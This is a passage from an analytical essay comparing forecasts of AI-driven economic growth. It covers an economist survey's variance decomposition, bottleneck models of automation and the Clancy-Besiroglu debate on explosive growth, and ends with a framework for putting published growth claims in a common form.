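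Growth forecasts in LEAP and the main survey were similar. LEAP's economists also had an overall median of 2.5% to 2030, and their median for the rapid scenario was 3.0%, slightly lower than the main survey's 3.3%. This similarity makes it less likely that the low forecasts were due to who happened to answer the main survey. LEAP also included computer scientists, whom the main survey didn't cover as a separate group. Their median for the rapid scenario was 5.0%, the highest of any group, and a quarter of them forecast 9.3% or more.

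In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected too little. This is some evidence that forecasters in general underestimate AI, and a reason to raise the survey's probabilities of rapid progress. It is weaker evidence about the growth forecasts for each scenario, because Todd scored predictions of things like benchmark results and AI companies' revenue, not GDP.

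The same month, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported a seemingly contrary finding by the Forecasting Research Institute. In each group, about four in five people expected the world at the end of 2030 to still look "much like" it did in 2026. Without the exact question, it is hard to know what "much like" includes. The figure is close to the combined probability that LEAP's groups had given to the slow and moderate scenarios, so it may be a loose description of a similar result. If so, "much like" 2026 would include a world with automated laboratories and robo-taxis that can drive anywhere.

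The article also reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic argued US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", a prospect he called outlandish. In their overall forecasts, the economists expect GDP to reach about the same level in 2050, after adjusting for inflation. Only Clark's figure is conditional, so the twenty-year gap doesn't measure how much they disagree.

A Financial Times survey of 94 economists, also from October 2026, is harder to compare with the others because its result gives no growth rate. According to 虎嗅网, 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity from AI over the next ten years. 三立新聞網's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業* (2026) calls the assessment extremely optimistic. But an economist who expects an extra half a percentage point of growth a year, and considers that significant, could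 give the same answer as one who expects an extra ten points.

For their September 2026 paper, Korinek and colleagues asked US adults what they expected from AI, then used the paper's model to work out what the answers implied for the economy. The median respondent's answers fit the middle of the paper's three scenarios, in which AI raises GDP by 8% by 2030. Spread over four years, that is about two percentage points of extra growth a year, which would bring total annual growth to about 4%.

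When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth, the median answer was 2.4%, rising to only 3.5% assuming rapid AI progress. The two surveys covered different people and slightly different years, so we can't compare them exactly. Still, the public's expectations about AI seem to imply faster growth in an economist's model than the public predicts. Either people don't work through what their expectations would mean for the economy, or they do and don't believe the model's economic assumptions.

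## How much disagreement is about AI and how much about economics

After comparing published forecasts, Cunningham concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over its present economic effect, how quickly it will spread, or how well it can replace services that people provide. Karger and colleagues quote this conclusion and reject it. In their survey, economists disagreed mostly about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy.

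Cunningham's evidence is that published estimates assume very different kinds of AI, but this doesn't show that the forecasters would agree if they assumed the same kind. Few of them say what growth they would expect from the other side's kind of AI. Acemoglu comes closest, with his remark about massive underestimates.

Other readers of this literature have reached different conclusions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to economists' belief that production bottlenecks seriously limit growth, which would make this a dispute about economics. According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu and Korinek disagree about whether AI's current limitations will last, while Goldman Sachs and the OECD disagree about whether the economy can absorb what AI can do.

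A survey has an advantage here, because each respondent gives both a probability for each scenario and a growth forecast for it.

### Four sources of variance

Suppose Fay and Gil forecast US growth to 2030 under two scenarios, rapid AI progress and anything slower:

| | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fay | 10% | 3% | 2% |
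| Gil | 30% | 5% | 2% |

These growth figures are means. In each scenario, both forecasters are uncertain about growth, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically fall from the mean, and its square is the variance.

To combine their views, toss a coin to choose Fay or Gil, choose a scenario using that person's probabilities, and then draw a growth rate from that person's forecast for the scenario. If we did this many times, the growth rates would have a variance of 2.15, which comes from four sources:

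- Fay and Gil are each unsure how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. This contributes 1.00.
- They disagree about growth under rapid progress, which contributes 0.15.
- They are each unsure which scenario will happen, which contributes 0.94.
- They disagree about how likely rapid progress is, which contributes 0.06.

Two of these numbers measure uncertainty that Fay and Gil would have even if they agreed about everything. Only the 0.15 and the 0.06 measure disagreement, so by this method they disagree more about growth than about AI.

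Karger and colleagues made the same calculation for their economists, treating the slow and moderate scenarios as one. They fitted a bell curve to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, both for the overall forecast and for the rapid scenario. From these they worked out what the economist must expect if progress isn't rapid. The results for growth from 2025 to 2029 were:

| Source of variance | Fay and Gil | Economists |
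| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 47% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 7% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 44% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement among the economists about growth within a scenario accounts for more than fifty times as much of the variance as disagreement about how likely each scenario is. The late 2040s are similar, with shares of 19.4% and 0.3%. The difference is even larger for labor force participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios makes up 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about their likelihood makes up 0.2%.

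The last two rows sum to 5.2% of the variance. Nearly all of this is economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and most of that uncertainty would remain if they all gave the same probabilities. A Twitter thread quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) wrongly describes the 5.2% as "attributable to disagreement about AI capabilities themselves".

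### Why disagreement about the scenarios counts for so little

Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The 0.3% figure is small despite this disagreement because they expect growth to be similar whether or not progress is rapid.

With two scenarios, the last component has a simple formula:

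Disagreement about the scenarios = (variance of people's probabilities) × *D*²

*D* is the gap between average expected growth under rapid progress and average expected growth otherwise. The larger *D* is, the more a given difference in the probabilities people assign to rapid progress changes their growth forecasts.

For Fay and Gil, *D* is 2.5. Gil gives rapid progress three times the probability that Fay does, so his forecast counts three times as much in the average for rapid progress, which is (3 + 3 × 5) / 4 = 4.5%. Their probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 have a variance of 0.01, and 0.01 × 2.5² ≈ 0.06, as in the list above.

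The formula also reproduces an example in the appendix to Karger and colleagues' paper. Their two invented forecasters give rapid progress probabilities of 40% and 10%, and *D* is 5.36. The formula gives 0.0225 × 5.36² = 0.65, which is 11% of the total variance of 6.05, the share they report. In that example, disagreement about the scenarios accounts for more of the variance than disagreement within them (3%), so the method can detect a dispute about AI when the scenarios lead to very different growth.

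For the real economists, the paper's main results include neither *D* nor the standard deviation of the probabilities, but we can estimate both from the published figures:

1. The standard deviation of the pooled growth forecasts is 1.494 points, so the total variance is 2.23.
2. The two components that involve differences between scenarios make up 5.1% of this, or 0.114. Together they equal *P* × (1 − *P*) × *D*², where *P* is the average probability of rapid progress.
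3. With *P* at 0.14, *D*² is 0.114 / 0.120, so *D* is about 1 point.
4. Disagreement about the scenarios is 0.3% of 2.23, or 0.0067. Dividing by *D*² gives a variance of about 0.007 for the probabilities, which is a standard deviation of about 0.08.

Both results fit the survey's other figures. The economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario, 3.3%, is about one percentage point above a weighted average of their medians for the other two scenarios. A standard deviation of 0.08 is roughly what we would expect if half of the probabilities fall between 6.7% and 20%.

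If the same economists, with the same probabilities, all thought that rapid progress would add 20 points to growth, disagreement about the scenarios would contribute 0.08² × 20² = 2.56 to the variance, more than the entire variance in the actual survey. If their disagreement within scenarios stayed at 0.36, nearly 90% of all disagreement would be about AI. The two kinds of disagreement would be equal if *D* were about 7.5 points.

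Most respondents judge that even rapid AI progress would add only about a percentage point to growth by 2030, so their disagreements about AI hardly affect their growth forecasts. The decomposition therefore depends on this shared economic judgment.

### What else the 16.1% contains

The 16.1% also includes disagreement about growth that is unrelated to AI. Suppose two economists think that rapid AI progress would add one point to growth. One expects low immigration and forecasts 2.5% growth with rapid progress and 1.5% without it. The other expects high immigration and forecasts 3.5% and 2.5%. They agree about AI's effect, but the decomposition counts the whole gap between them as disagreement within scenarios.

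Subtracting each person's slow-scenario forecast from their rapid-scenario forecast would remove this. Both economists would then have the same difference, one point. The spread of these differences across respondents would measure disagreement about how faster AI progress affects growth. Karger and colleagues asked for both forecasts and did a similar subtraction with group medians to estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate. The slow scenario still includes some AI progress, so a scenario in which AI stopped improving would be a better baseline.

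The appendix allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Of the 16.1%, 10.5 points come from disagreement about growth under slow or moderate progress and 5.6 from disagreement about growth under rapid progress. These shares imply that economists' growth expectations have a standard deviation of about half a percentage point if progress isn't rapid and about one percentage point if it is. If the entire half-point spread were unrelated to AI and carried over unchanged to the rapid scenario, it would account for about 12 of the 16.1 points. The remaining 4 would be disagreement about the effect of rapid AI progress, which is more than ten times the 0.3% for disagreement about the scenarios.

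Some of the 16.1% is also disagreement about AI progress itself. Because the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, it counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement within a scenario. Economists differ widely on this, and the middle half of their probabilities for slow progress runs from 17% to 60%. But the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so the effect is small. If the slow scenario's share of the two scenarios' combined probability has a standard deviation of about 0.3 across people, this disagreement adds a little over 1% of the total variance. That is several times the published 0.3% but far below 16.1%.

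Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have imagined different mixtures of AI capabilities, since each scenario combines office work, research and robotics. One economist might accept the rapid scenario but assume that robots lag behind, while another takes the whole description literally. If they then forecast different growth, the decomposition attributes the difference to economics, even though they actually disagree about AI. Two people could also agree on what the scenario means, but one might imagine AI that only just meets the description and the other AI that far exceeds it.

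The researchers think these problems had a limited effect. In their written explanations, respondents who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This consistency is somewhat reassuring, but people who agree that robots will lag can still disagree about whether the lag will be two years or twenty.

The method works less well for forecasters who think rapid progress would bring explosive growth. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress an 8% chance and thinks it would bring growth of about 20%. Otherwise she expects 2%, with a standard deviation of one point. These beliefs are consistent, and her overall 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 0.8%, 2.1% and 4.0%. A bell curve fitted to those three numbers has a variance of about 1.6, but the difference between her two scenarios alone adds 0.08 × 0.92 × 18², or about 24,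 to the true variance. The calculation would therefore give a negative variance for growth without rapid progress, which is impossible, and she would be excluded as incoherent.

Karger and colleagues note that a forecast can look incoherent because of the fitted curve as well as the person's beliefs. They report excluding 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts for apparent incoherence, depending on the question and period, although an appendix table gives 7% for growth to 2030. They also cap growth at 10% in the pooled distributions so that outliers don't dominate the variance. We don't know how many of the excluded economists expected explosive growth, and for 2030 there were probably few. But we can't learn much about why people who forecast explosive growth disagree with everyone else from a method that removes or caps their forecasts.

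### AI after 2030

Disagreement about AI is harder to separate from disagreement about economics for the late 2040s, because the scenarios stop in 2030. The decomposition counts any disagreement about how much AI will improve after 2030 as disagreement within a scenario, which Karger and colleagues interpret as economic.

McCluskey's forecasts are an extreme example. If an economist adopted his 49% probability of rapid progress but kept the economists' median growth forecasts, her growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise by less than half a percentage point and remain far below his forecast of 32%. The decomposition would therefore attribute nearly all of the gap to economics, although his forecast depends partly on what he predicts AI will be able to do in the 2030s.

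On Bayesian Investor, McCluskey accepts that his disagreement with the median respondent about 2030 may be mostly about how fast AI spreads. But for periods of ten years or more, he objects to separating what AI can do from how fast businesses adopt it. If AI can start and run companies, adoption doesn't have to depend on existing firms reorganizing. New companies staffed mostly by AI could replace them, without the usual difficulty of hiring people.

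Suppose one forecaster thinks the AI of 2040 will be able to run an insurance company, from pricing policies to paying claims, and another thinks it will still need human managers. The first might expect new companies to take over the industry in five years, and the second might expect the established insurers to spend twenty years adapting. They disagree about diffusion because they disagree about AI. A condition that specified AI's abilities in 2040 would remove much of this disagreement, but one that specified them only up to 2030 would leave all of it.

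McCluskey's argument doesn't apply to every kind of delay. A law that requires a licensed person to approve each claim would slow down a new company as much as an old one, however capable its AI. Some disagreement about diffusion would therefore remain even if everyone agreed about AI's abilities.

### How far the two findings conflict

Cunningham compared published estimates, including those from models of explosive growth. The 16.1% and 0.3% figures come from comparing economists with one another, few of whom expect anything close to explosive growth. Both findings could therefore be correct, because AI progress could explain most of the gap between Acemoglu and the GATE model but little of the gap between two economists who forecast 2% and 3%.

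The findings can also differ because a forecaster's probability of rapid progress is multiplied by the growth it would add, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Suppose Hana and Ivo both expect growth of 2.3% without rapid progress. Hana gives rapid progress a 14% chance and thinks it would add one percentage point, like the surveyed economists. Ivo gives it a 50% chance and thinks it would add 20. Hana's overall forecast is 2.4% and Ivo's is 12.3%, a gap of about 9.9 points.

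We can turn Hana's forecast into Ivo's by changing one belief at a time:

| Belief changed first | Part of the gap due to AI progress | Part of the gap due to its effect on growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of rapid progress | 0.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth that rapid progress adds | 7.2 points | 2.7 points |

AI progress accounts for 4% of the gap in the first row and 73% in the second. Neither figure is the true share, because most of the gap exists only when both beliefs change. The dispute seems to be about whether AGI is coming if one assumes that AGI would bring explosive growth, but views on AI hardly matter if one starts from the surveyed economists' view of growth.

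For the wider dispute, the survey's medians are better evidence against Cunningham's conclusion than the decomposition is. If the economists disagreed with modelers of explosive growth only about the probability of advanced AI, their growth forecasts should rise sharply when they are told to assume it. They rose only to 3.3% for the years to 2030 and to 3.5% for the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues also found that economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had only slightly higher overall growth forecasts than the others, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped substantially.

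Because the rapid scenario falls short of full automation and ends in 2030, these results don't rule out a larger role for disagreement about AI, but they make it hard to argue that people largely agree about the economics. An economist who expects 3.5% growth fifteen years after AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks must disagree with McCluskey either about further AI progress or about the economics, meaning how quickly such AI spreads or how much it adds to output.

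### Cunningham's later view

Cunningham's unfinished April draft, *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), discusses the survey but not the variance decomposition. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot, and argues that it would have unprecedented economic effects. He lists the survey's respondents among the people who seem to think the world could have AGI without such effects.

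This is a considerable change from his 2025 conclusion. He thinks the rapid scenario is close to his own definition of AGI, and notes that another twenty years of progress would follow it. Yet by his reading, the respondents expect annual growth to be only 1.5 percentage points higher in that scenario than under slow progress. That figure matches the gap between the economists' medians for the late 2040s.

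Cunningham also considers whether respondents gave moderate medians because they thought AGI could either raise or lower GDP. In that case, he argues, their ranges should be much wider, and the low end should fall when they assume rapid progress. But for growth to 2030, the economists' median 10th percentile rises from 1.0% overall to 1.2% in the rapid scenario.

Cunningham still isn't sure how much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. Some economists expect modest growth because they think a few essential tasks will still need people. He replies that if such a bottleneck exists, AI can't yet do everything people can, so we are "still in the pre-AGI world". By his definition, these economists disagree with him about when AGI will arrive, and he says he would like to understand why they are confident that it is decades away. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses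 people at most tasks but not all, so the same bottleneck could hold back growth. The decomposition would count a disagreement about the bottleneck's size as economic.

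## Why some economists expect modest growth even from very capable AI

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas believe the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10% a year in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" within the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. That rate is modest compared with models of explosive growth, but it is at least twice the usual 2% and higher than the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected even with rapid AI progress.

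Moll and Imas say they aren't making a forecast, but Moll has bet money on a similar claim. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he agrees to pay the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises by at least 15% within a year. Otherwise, he receives $10,000. Moll comes out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is below 20%. His willingness to bet suggests that he thinks the chance is below 20%, but doesn't show how far below.

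### Moll and Imas's argument

Moll and Imas begin by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, because they expect the answers to imply lower growth than people would predict if asked about growth directly. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, the economy would have to grow by about 6.1% a year for the next ten to still double in 15 years.

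This is a useful check on intuition, but it can't show how large the economy will be. Someone who expects AI workers to outnumber people soon may find a tenfold increase believable.

Moll and Imas then grant that explosive growth is possible in theory. They say that a standard textbook growth model can produce it with innocuous-looking inputs, because automation lets savings buy more labor. Their objection is that such models make five assumptions, all of which would have to hold in practice:

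1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and don't shift their spending to messy jobs, scarce physical resources or "relational" goods, where the human contact is part of what they pay for.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

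Assumptions about buyers and investment alone can make a large difference to growth forecasts. Unlike immigrants, AI workers wouldn't spend wages, so their owners or someone else would have to buy or invest what they produce. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which growth is 11.7% or 2.2% depending only on how saving responds to automation.

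It is less clear that all five are necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example of 30% growth, technology doesn't improve at all. Moll and Imas point out that Korinek and colleagues' model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. But even in that scenario, AI does less than half of cognitive work, so double-digit growth in that model doesn't seem to require automating the whole economy.

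If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be only 17%. But like Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections, they are probably correlated, since AI that can automate research should also be good at messy jobs and at defending computer networks.

Moll and Imas suggest why people might expect too much growth. AI insiders may extrapolate from the rapid change around them, engage in motivated reasoning, or trust growth theory too much because its mathematics is elegant. These explanations matter only if the insiders are wrong, and a similar one could be given for economists' forecasts, since economists may be extrapolating from a long period of 2% growth.

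### How bottlenecks limit output

The assumption about spending matters because, if people spend less on whatever AI makes cheap, the work that AI can't do becomes a larger part of the economy and a bottleneck to growth.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch between two things when their relative price changes. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, people use only about 5% more of it, so they spend less on it. Economists call such tasks complements.

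With equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, total output works like average speed on a car trip. If you drive half the distance at unlimited speed, your average speed only doubles, because the other half takes as long as before. Similarly, suppose AI multiplies productivity by *x* in a share *s* of tasks, and workers stay in their old jobs. Total output is then multiplied by:

1 / (*s*/*x* + 1 − *s*)

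As the productivity gain *x* in a share *s* of tasks grows without limit, the factor by which output rises approaches 1 / (1 − *s*). If *s* is one half, output can at most double. A tenfold gain already produces most of that increase, raising output by a factor of 1.82.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of software, which accounts for about 2% of the US economy. If all software became free, the formula implies that output would be multiplied by 1/0.98, a rise of about 2%.

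The limit is much higher if workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. When half the tasks no longer need people, each of the others can have twice as many workers. Output is then multiplied by 1 / (1 − *s*)². The following table assumes unlimited productivity in the automated tasks and spreads the gain over 20 years:

| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay put | Growth per year | Output if workers move | Growth per year |
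| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% | 4 times | 7.2% |
| 75% | 4 times | 7.2% | 16 times | 14.9% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12.2% | 100 times | 25.9% |
| 99% | 100 times | 25.9% | 10,000 times | 58.5% |

So "AI that can do nearly everything" could mean very different growth rates depending on whether "nearly" means 90% or 99%.

When *s* = 1, no human tasks remain to limit output, and the formula divides by zero. Output wouldn't become infinite, because machines take time and resources to build, but people could keep reinvesting output in more machines, so growth could continue. With partial automation, AI stops adding to growth once the economy has fully adopted it. A small change in the premise, from "most tasks" to "all tasks", can therefore turn a limited increase in output into lasting rapid growth.

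### Are the bottlenecks strong enough?

Potlogea and Ho had already replied to the bottleneck argument in 2025. GATE includes bottlenecks, but its default settings correspond to an elasticity of about 0.61 rather than 0.5. In the simple calculation where workers stay in their current tasks, that small change raises the limit from 2 to 2.9 times current output when AI automates half of tasks, and from 10 to about 35 times when it automates 90%. Potlogea and Ho report that even much stronger bottlenecks usually failed to prevent large accelerations in their simulations. They also worry that adding more bottlenecks to reduce the model's growth might force it to produce the answer they wanted.

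Partial automation can raise output by only a limited amount, but if it happens quickly, growth can still be very fast for a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu list a sudden burst of automation as one of three drivers of explosive growth. In the simple calculation, with GATE's elasticity and workers moving to the remaining tasks, automating 30% of tasks raises output about 2.5-fold. That is growth of 4.6% a year if the gain is spread over 20 years, or about 20% a year over five.

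Nobody knows the right elasticity. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and the economist Philip Trammell, includes the complaint that no data exist on the elasticities of consumer demand. The figure of 0.5 is therefore an illustration, and the exact limits in the table shouldn't count for much in the dispute.

### Cunningham's consistency test

Cunningham applied a test to two people who expect very capable AI but little extra growth. Tyler Cowen, an economist, expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, expects growth to stay close to its 2% trend.

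An extra half a percentage point of growth a year for 20 years makes the economy only about 10% larger. If human-level AI arrives and spreads within that time, the forecast implies that machines able to do people's work raise output by that little. By the bottleneck formula, unlimited productivity in less than 10% of tasks would have the same effect if workers stayed in their current tasks.

Cowen and Karpathy could reply that AI will spread slowly, so the 10% is only the part of the gain that arrives in the first 20 years. But at half a point a year, AI would take about 140 years to double output. Anyone who expects a large eventual gain must therefore expect either that adoption will take more than a century or that growth will pick up later.

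They could also reply that AI will automate only a narrow range of work. This makes the low forecast consistent, but it changes the premise, because a system that can take over less than a tenth of the economy's tasks isn't human-level AI in Cunningham's sense. The disagreement would then be about AI's abilities.

A third possible reply is that GDP will leave out much of what AI contributes. Trammell argues that general-purpose robots able to copy themselves could cause an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse. He defines growth in real consumption as the average growth in the quantities of different goods, weighted by spending on each. Suppose the quantity of AI-made films doubles every year, but films have become so cheap that they account for only 1% of spending. They would add one percentage point to measured growth, however much people enjoy them. Moll and Imas also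 think GDP may not fully capture AI's benefits. But anyone who defends a low growth forecast this way concedes that AI could affect people's lives much more than the forecast suggests.

### Clancy and Besiroglu's odds

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the explosive-growth paper with Erdil, gave odds on the same question. They discussed AI that can perform most or all of the tasks people do, including running companies and designing scientific experiments. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average rate, or about 20% a year, sustained for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

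Besiroglu also thought AI this capable was about 80% likely to arrive this century. Combined with his 65% odds that such AI would cause explosive growth, that implies a 52% chance of both. Even if Clancy accepted the 80%, his own odds on growth would give him 8% to 16%, at least 36 percentage points lower.

However, their premise allows for both partial and full automation. Growth of 20% a year for a decade multiplies output by 6.2. In the simple calculation with an elasticity of 0.5, AI would have to take over 84% of tasks within ten years to produce that gain if workers don't move to the remaining tasks, or 60% if they do. So Clancy and Besiroglu could both accept "most or all" while one imagines enough automation to produce that gain and the other does not. They also disagree about how quickly automation would happen.

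Clancy's main argument draws on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which treats AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation. In Clancy's version, inventing new technology requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped, and each needs 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks a year, the freed workers can supply the extra hours, and growth stays at 2%. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up a great deal or reaches every task. Clancy thinks history fits this account, because machines replaced dockworkers and human calculators without accelerating growth.

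Besiroglu replied that earlier machines automated small parts of production and often required costly changes elsewhere, whereas AI that can do anything a person can could take over many tasks at once. The computing power used to train AI was also doubling every six months, so he expected that within a few decades it would grow from enough to automate 20% of tasks to enough to automate 90%. He said Clancy would need to show that AI can't automate perhaps a quarter or more of all tasks. Even then, Besiroglu thought, AI could raise output by "one or two orders of magnitude", or ten to a hundred times. The table's 16-fold increase at 75% automation is near the bottom of that range, and it depends on workers moving.

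Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Crops take time to grow, some jobs can be learned only by doing them, many professions require a license, and people may want human judges and performers. AI might also intensify contests such as advertising, where one company's gain is mostly another's loss.

Besiroglu argued that some of these obstacles could be overcome. A company that now launches one rocket, studies the failure and tries again a year later could launch dozens of designs at once. A scarce material would limit growth only if the economy couldn't do without it, find a substitute or greatly expand its supply. Clancy replied that many small bottlenecks could together prevent explosive growth, even if no single one did. He also thought Besiroglu's solutions were speculative. The dispute is hard to settle with examples, because Clancy can always suggest another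 obstacle and Besiroglu another way around it.

By the end, Besiroglu thought any probability from 25% to 75% was reasonable for explosive growth given AGI. Clancy's estimate of 10% to 20% is still below that range.

Clancy's later Asterisk article, *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), describes two attempts by the Forecasting Research Institute to bring the sides closer. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster initially gave a 5% chance, and the median AI expert a 25% chance, that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. After the groups exchanged arguments, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up study, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning the other side's arguments, but their forecasts still didn't converge.

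Clancy concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. That seems plausible for a question so far outside experience. But the tournament question didn't assume that advanced AI arrives, so its results don't show how much of the gap in forecasts was about economics.

### Late acceleration or none

Some economists who expect modest growth think fast growth will still come, but later. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and say they won't argue about 2080 or 2100. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that still need people "weak links". For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. According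 to a translation on 虎嗅网, he thinks AI could still transform the economy over several decades and perhaps raise growth above 5% a year. Jones began working for Anthropic on June 30, 2026, after finishing the article.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. In their model, AI gradually takes over tasks in production and research. Coey reports that the model predicts output only 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But according to Clancy, growth in their simulations exceeds 20% under some assumptions and stays at its usual rate under others.

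Besiroglu thinks that if AI proves a poor substitute for human labor, explosive growth will probably be delayed rather than prevented. Once AI automates the last bottlenecks, the productivity gains they were holding back could arrive suddenly. Clancy sees a real possibility that growth never becomes explosive, because new bottlenecks may replace the old ones, or the sectors where intelligence helps least may come to dominate the economy.

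People who disagree about whether AI will eventually automate every task can make the same forecast for 20 years from now. Suppose Julia and Karl both expect AI to automate half of all tasks by then, and both assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, unlimited productivity in automated tasks and workers who don't move to other tasks. Julia expects AI to take over 2.5% of the original tasks each year until none are left, while Karl expects it to take over 3.4% of the remaining tasks each year, so that people always have some work.

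| Period | Julia: tasks automated by the end | Julia: average growth from AI | Karl: tasks automated by the end | Karl: average growth from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 20 years | 50% | 3.5% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Next 10 years | 75% | 7.2% | 65% | 3.5% |
| Next 5 years | 87.5% | 14.9% | 70% | 3.5% |

Julia expects slower growth than Karl in the first year, 2.6% compared with 3.5%, even though only she expects an explosion. A few years of modest growth would therefore count against forecasts of an early boom, but wouldn't show whether Julia or Karl is right about later decades.

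## How to compare and test growth forecasts fairly

Julia and Karl give identical forecasts for the next 20 years, so anyone who compared only those numbers would think they agreed. Published forecasts are harder to compare because they also come in different units. Before comparing two growth claims, it helps to write down eight things about each:

1. the measure, such as TFP, labor productivity, GDP or GDP per person
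2. the place
3. the period, and whether the figure is a yearly rate or a total
4. the baseline, meaning whether the figure is all growth or only the growth that AI adds
5. the condition, including whether firms use the AI or could merely do so
6. the author's probability for that condition
7. the statistic, such as a mean, a median or an upper limit
8. the status, meaning whether the figure is an assumption, a model's output or something the author believes

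Many claims leave several of these out. Moll and Imas list three claims as predictions of double-digit growth. Two of them are from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says AI could push growth to 10% or 15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says the coming decade "could see" 30% or more. Neither gives a probability, so we can't tell whether they expect such growth or only consider it possible.

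In the third example, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, but the words they quote don't specify how often the economy would double. One doubling in ten years would require growth of 7.2% a year, and two would require 14.9%.

### Five claims in the same form

The table does this for five claims from earlier sections. A blank cell means that the author hasn't answered.

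| | Acemoglu | Goldman Sachs | Korinek and Suh | GATE | Moll and Imas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published figure | At most 0.66% in total | About 1.5 points a year | 18% a year | About 30% a year | 4–5% a year |
| Measure | TFP | Labor productivity | GDP | GWP | GDP |
| Place | United States | United States | Advanced economies | World | Advanced economies |
| Period | Ten years | Ten years after wide adoption | After year 20 | By 2035 | Next 10 to 15 years |
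| Baseline | Extra growth | Extra growth | Total growth | Total growth | Total growth |
| Condition | AI of about 2023, no AGI | AI of a fixed ability, widely used | AI does all tasks after 20 years | AI can do all tasks, given enough computing power | None |
| Probability of the condition | | | | | Not needed |
| Statistic | Upper limit | | One simulated path | One simulated path | |
| Status | Belief, based on a formula | Model's output | Model's output | Model's output | Belief |
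| Extra GDP growth per year | 0.10–0.15 points | 1.5 points | 16 points | 27 points | 2–3 points |

The last row converts the published figures to a common unit. A total over *n* years becomes a yearly rate of (1 + total)^(1/*n*) − 1, so Acemoglu's own estimate for GDP, 1% to 1.5% over ten years, comes to 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs's figure for labor productivity also applies to GDP if total hours worked stay the same. For the other three claims, the table subtracts an assumed growth rate without AI of 3% for the world and 2% for advanced economies.

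Readers cannot infer the missing probabilities from the authors' other remarks. For example, Acemoglu called a 10% to 20% chance of AGI within five to ten years an overestimate, but his own estimate could be 9% or 0.1%, which would imply very different mean forecasts. Moll and Imas call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" without giving a probability.

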